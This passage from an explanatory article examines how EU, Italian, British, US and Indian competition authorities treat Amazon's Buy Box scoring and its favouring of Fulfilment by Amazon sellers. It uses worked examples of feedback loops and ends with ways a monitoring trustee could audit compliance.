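These terms cover Amazon's stores in the European Economic Area except in Italy, where the AGCM's order already applied. The promise that deals most directly with scoring expires first.

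Displaying a second offer could weaken a feedback loop without any change to the scores. Suppose 160 of the 200 people who buy a kettle each week take the default offer, and no second offer is displayed. The winner gets 160 orders from these buyers and the runner-up gets none. If 15% of them would choose a second offer, displaying one gives the winner 136 orders and the runner-up 24, which cuts the gap by 30%, to 112. If all the feedback runs through those orders, a loop strength of 0.9 falls to 0.63. A lasting advantage would then grow to less than three times its original size, instead of ten times.

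If only 2% choose the second offer, the loop strength falls only to about 0.86. The benefit therefore depends on whether shoppers notice the offer. The commitments provide for a review of its presentation if it attracts too little attention. They also do little for a seller like Ben, whose kettle has the same price as Ana's, because Amazon has no duty to show his offer second unless his delivery differs enough from hers.

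There is little public evidence of the commitments' effects. Amazon dropped Prime eligibility from its Buy Box criteria in seven EU stores in June 2023, but it still rewards fast delivery. Waldfogel found that Amazon's own products lost about ten places in search, but that drop came a few months later, was in a different ranking and also occurred outside Europe. It therefore doesn't show that merchant-fulfilled sellers started winning more Buy Boxes.

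Britain's CMA accepted similar promises in November 2023, including one to treat offers equally when choosing the Featured Offer. An independent trustee monitors compliance there too.

### Does the Digital Markets Act cover scoring rules?

The EU's Digital Markets Act sets rules in advance for very large platforms that the European Commission has designated as "gatekeepers". Amazon has had to follow them since March 2024. Article 6(5) prohibits a gatekeeper from ranking its own products and services more favourably than similar ones from other companies. It also requires "transparent, fair and non-discriminatory conditions" for ranking.

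The act defines ranking broadly enough to include the Buy Box. The definition covers the relative prominence of goods and services, whatever technology produces it, even when the platform shows only one result. The act's introductory text lists ratings among the forms of prominence and extends the duty to any measure with an equivalent effect.

There are therefore good grounds for applying Article 6(5) to the data that go into a score as well as to the final ranking. Suppose Amazon ran every offer through the same formula but left late deliveries out of the data for FBA orders. An inspector who checked only the formula would find nothing wrong, even though the ranking would still favour FBA.

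It is less clear whether the article protects Ben against Ana. The ban on favouring the gatekeeper's own products fits a contest between Ben and Amazon's retail arm, but Ana owns her kettle even if Amazon stores it. Ben could argue that Amazon is favouring its own logistics service, or that different counting rules for two independent sellers are discriminatory conditions. Amazon could answer that it is ranking kettles, not delivery companies, and that it has better information about FBA orders. Ben's better argument seems to be the requirement of fair conditions, because it doesn't depend on who owns the kettle.

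In March 2024 the Commission said it was gathering information on whether Amazon favoured its own-brand products over other companies' products in its store.

### The American case against Amazon

The FTC and a group of states sued Amazon in September 2023, alleging that it unlawfully maintains monopolies in two markets, one serving shoppers and the other serving sellers. Two parts of the case concern Fulfillment by Amazon (FBA) and the choice of seller.

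The FTC first alleges, much as in the Italian case, that Amazon in effect makes sellers use FBA to get the Prime badge, which raises the cost of selling on other sites. It points to Seller Fulfilled Prime, which Amazon closed to new sellers in 2019. According to the complaint, sellers in the programme had met Amazon's delivery requirement more than 95% of the time in 2018. If that is right, poor delivery is not a convincing reason for the closure. Amazon reopened the programme to new sellers in 2023 and says its practices benefit shoppers and sellers.

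The second allegation is that Amazon punishes sellers who offer lower prices elsewhere, for example by removing their offers from the Buy Box. Gleason and colleagues found that a cheaper offer at Walmart raised the chance of the Buy Box disappearing by only 0.2 percentage points, which is some evidence that Amazon did not often punish sellers this way in 2024. But the threat can work even if Amazon seldom carries it out, because sellers who fear losing the Buy Box may never offer the lower price.

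The FTC describes a feedback loop, which Amazon calls its flywheel, in which shoppers attract sellers and the sellers' products attract more shoppers. The FTC argues that Amazon stops rivals from becoming large enough to start their own. As with the Italian warehouses, this loop affects competition between marketplaces, so the FTC does not need to show that Ana's score rises because her earlier score was high.

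In September 2024 the judge, John Chun, allowed the federal claims to go ahead and separated the questions of liability and remedies. As of September 2025, the liability trial was due to begin in February 2027, so no US court appears to have decided yet whether Amazon's treatment of FBA sellers is unlawful.

Investigators at India's competition commission concluded in 2024 that Amazon and its rival Flipkart had favoured certain sellers, including in search results. Their report was not a ruling by the commission.

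### Unequal treatment can be enough

None of these authorities had to prove that a higher score today leads to a higher score tomorrow.

| | What the authority has to show | Does it have to show harm to competition? |
|---|---|---|
| Italian decision | Dominance, and use of it to favour FBA | Yes, at least that the conduct could cause it |
| EU commitments | Competition concerns that Amazon's promises resolve | No final proof |
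| Article 6(5) | A designated gatekeeper, and unequal treatment or unfair conditions in ranking | No |
| US case | Monopoly power, and conduct that excludes rivals | Yes |

A fixed advantage can meet all of these tests. If Amazon gives every FBA offer the same bonus for ten years, rival carriers may lose most of their customers even though the bonus never grows. If an authority had to measure the strength of the feedback loop before acting, it would need an experiment that only the platform can run, and the harm would continue while it waited.

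The Digital Markets Act is easier to enforce because it doesn't require proof of harm, but it may also cover differences in treatment that matter little to buyers or sellers. The Italian and American tests give Amazon more room to argue that its rules improve deliveries. They also take longer to apply, and the Italian case is still in the courts five years after the decision.

Feedback matters especially when an authority chooses a remedy. The Italian Competition Authority said it imposed its measures on Amazon to restore competitive conditions immediately. Applying the same rules to all sellers can do that if a favoured seller had a constant advantage, but a strong feedback loop could keep that seller ahead long after Amazon stops favouring it.

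### How a trustee could check the result

A monitoring trustee with access to Amazon's data could rerun 10,000 past Buy Box selections, changing an offer's label in each from Fulfilment by Amazon (FBA) to merchant-fulfilled but keeping its price, promised delivery date and seller's record the same. If the winner changes in 300 of them, the label still affects selection.

The trustee should then repeat the replay with complaints counted in the same way for every seller. If the first replay changes no winners but the second changes, say, 400, the formula treats the two services alike and the unequal treatment comes from the metrics.

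These replays would test whether Amazon follows the rules, but not whether competition has recovered. To measure that, the trustee would have to track whether merchant-fulfilled sellers who match FBA on price, delivery and service win a larger share of Buy Boxes over at least one full scoring period. If the rules are equal but the share stays low, the old ratings may be holding these sellers back, and the authority could consider a temporary boost or a reset of the scores.

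In the Italian case, the trustee would also need figures on the companies that the authority said Amazon had harmed. It could record how many Prime parcels independent carriers deliver, how many sellers leave FBA without losing Prime, and how many of those sellers start offering their full range on other marketplaces. Ben might win more Buy Boxes under the new rules while every carrier that competes with Amazon still loses business. The order would then have helped him without repairing the market it was meant to protect.
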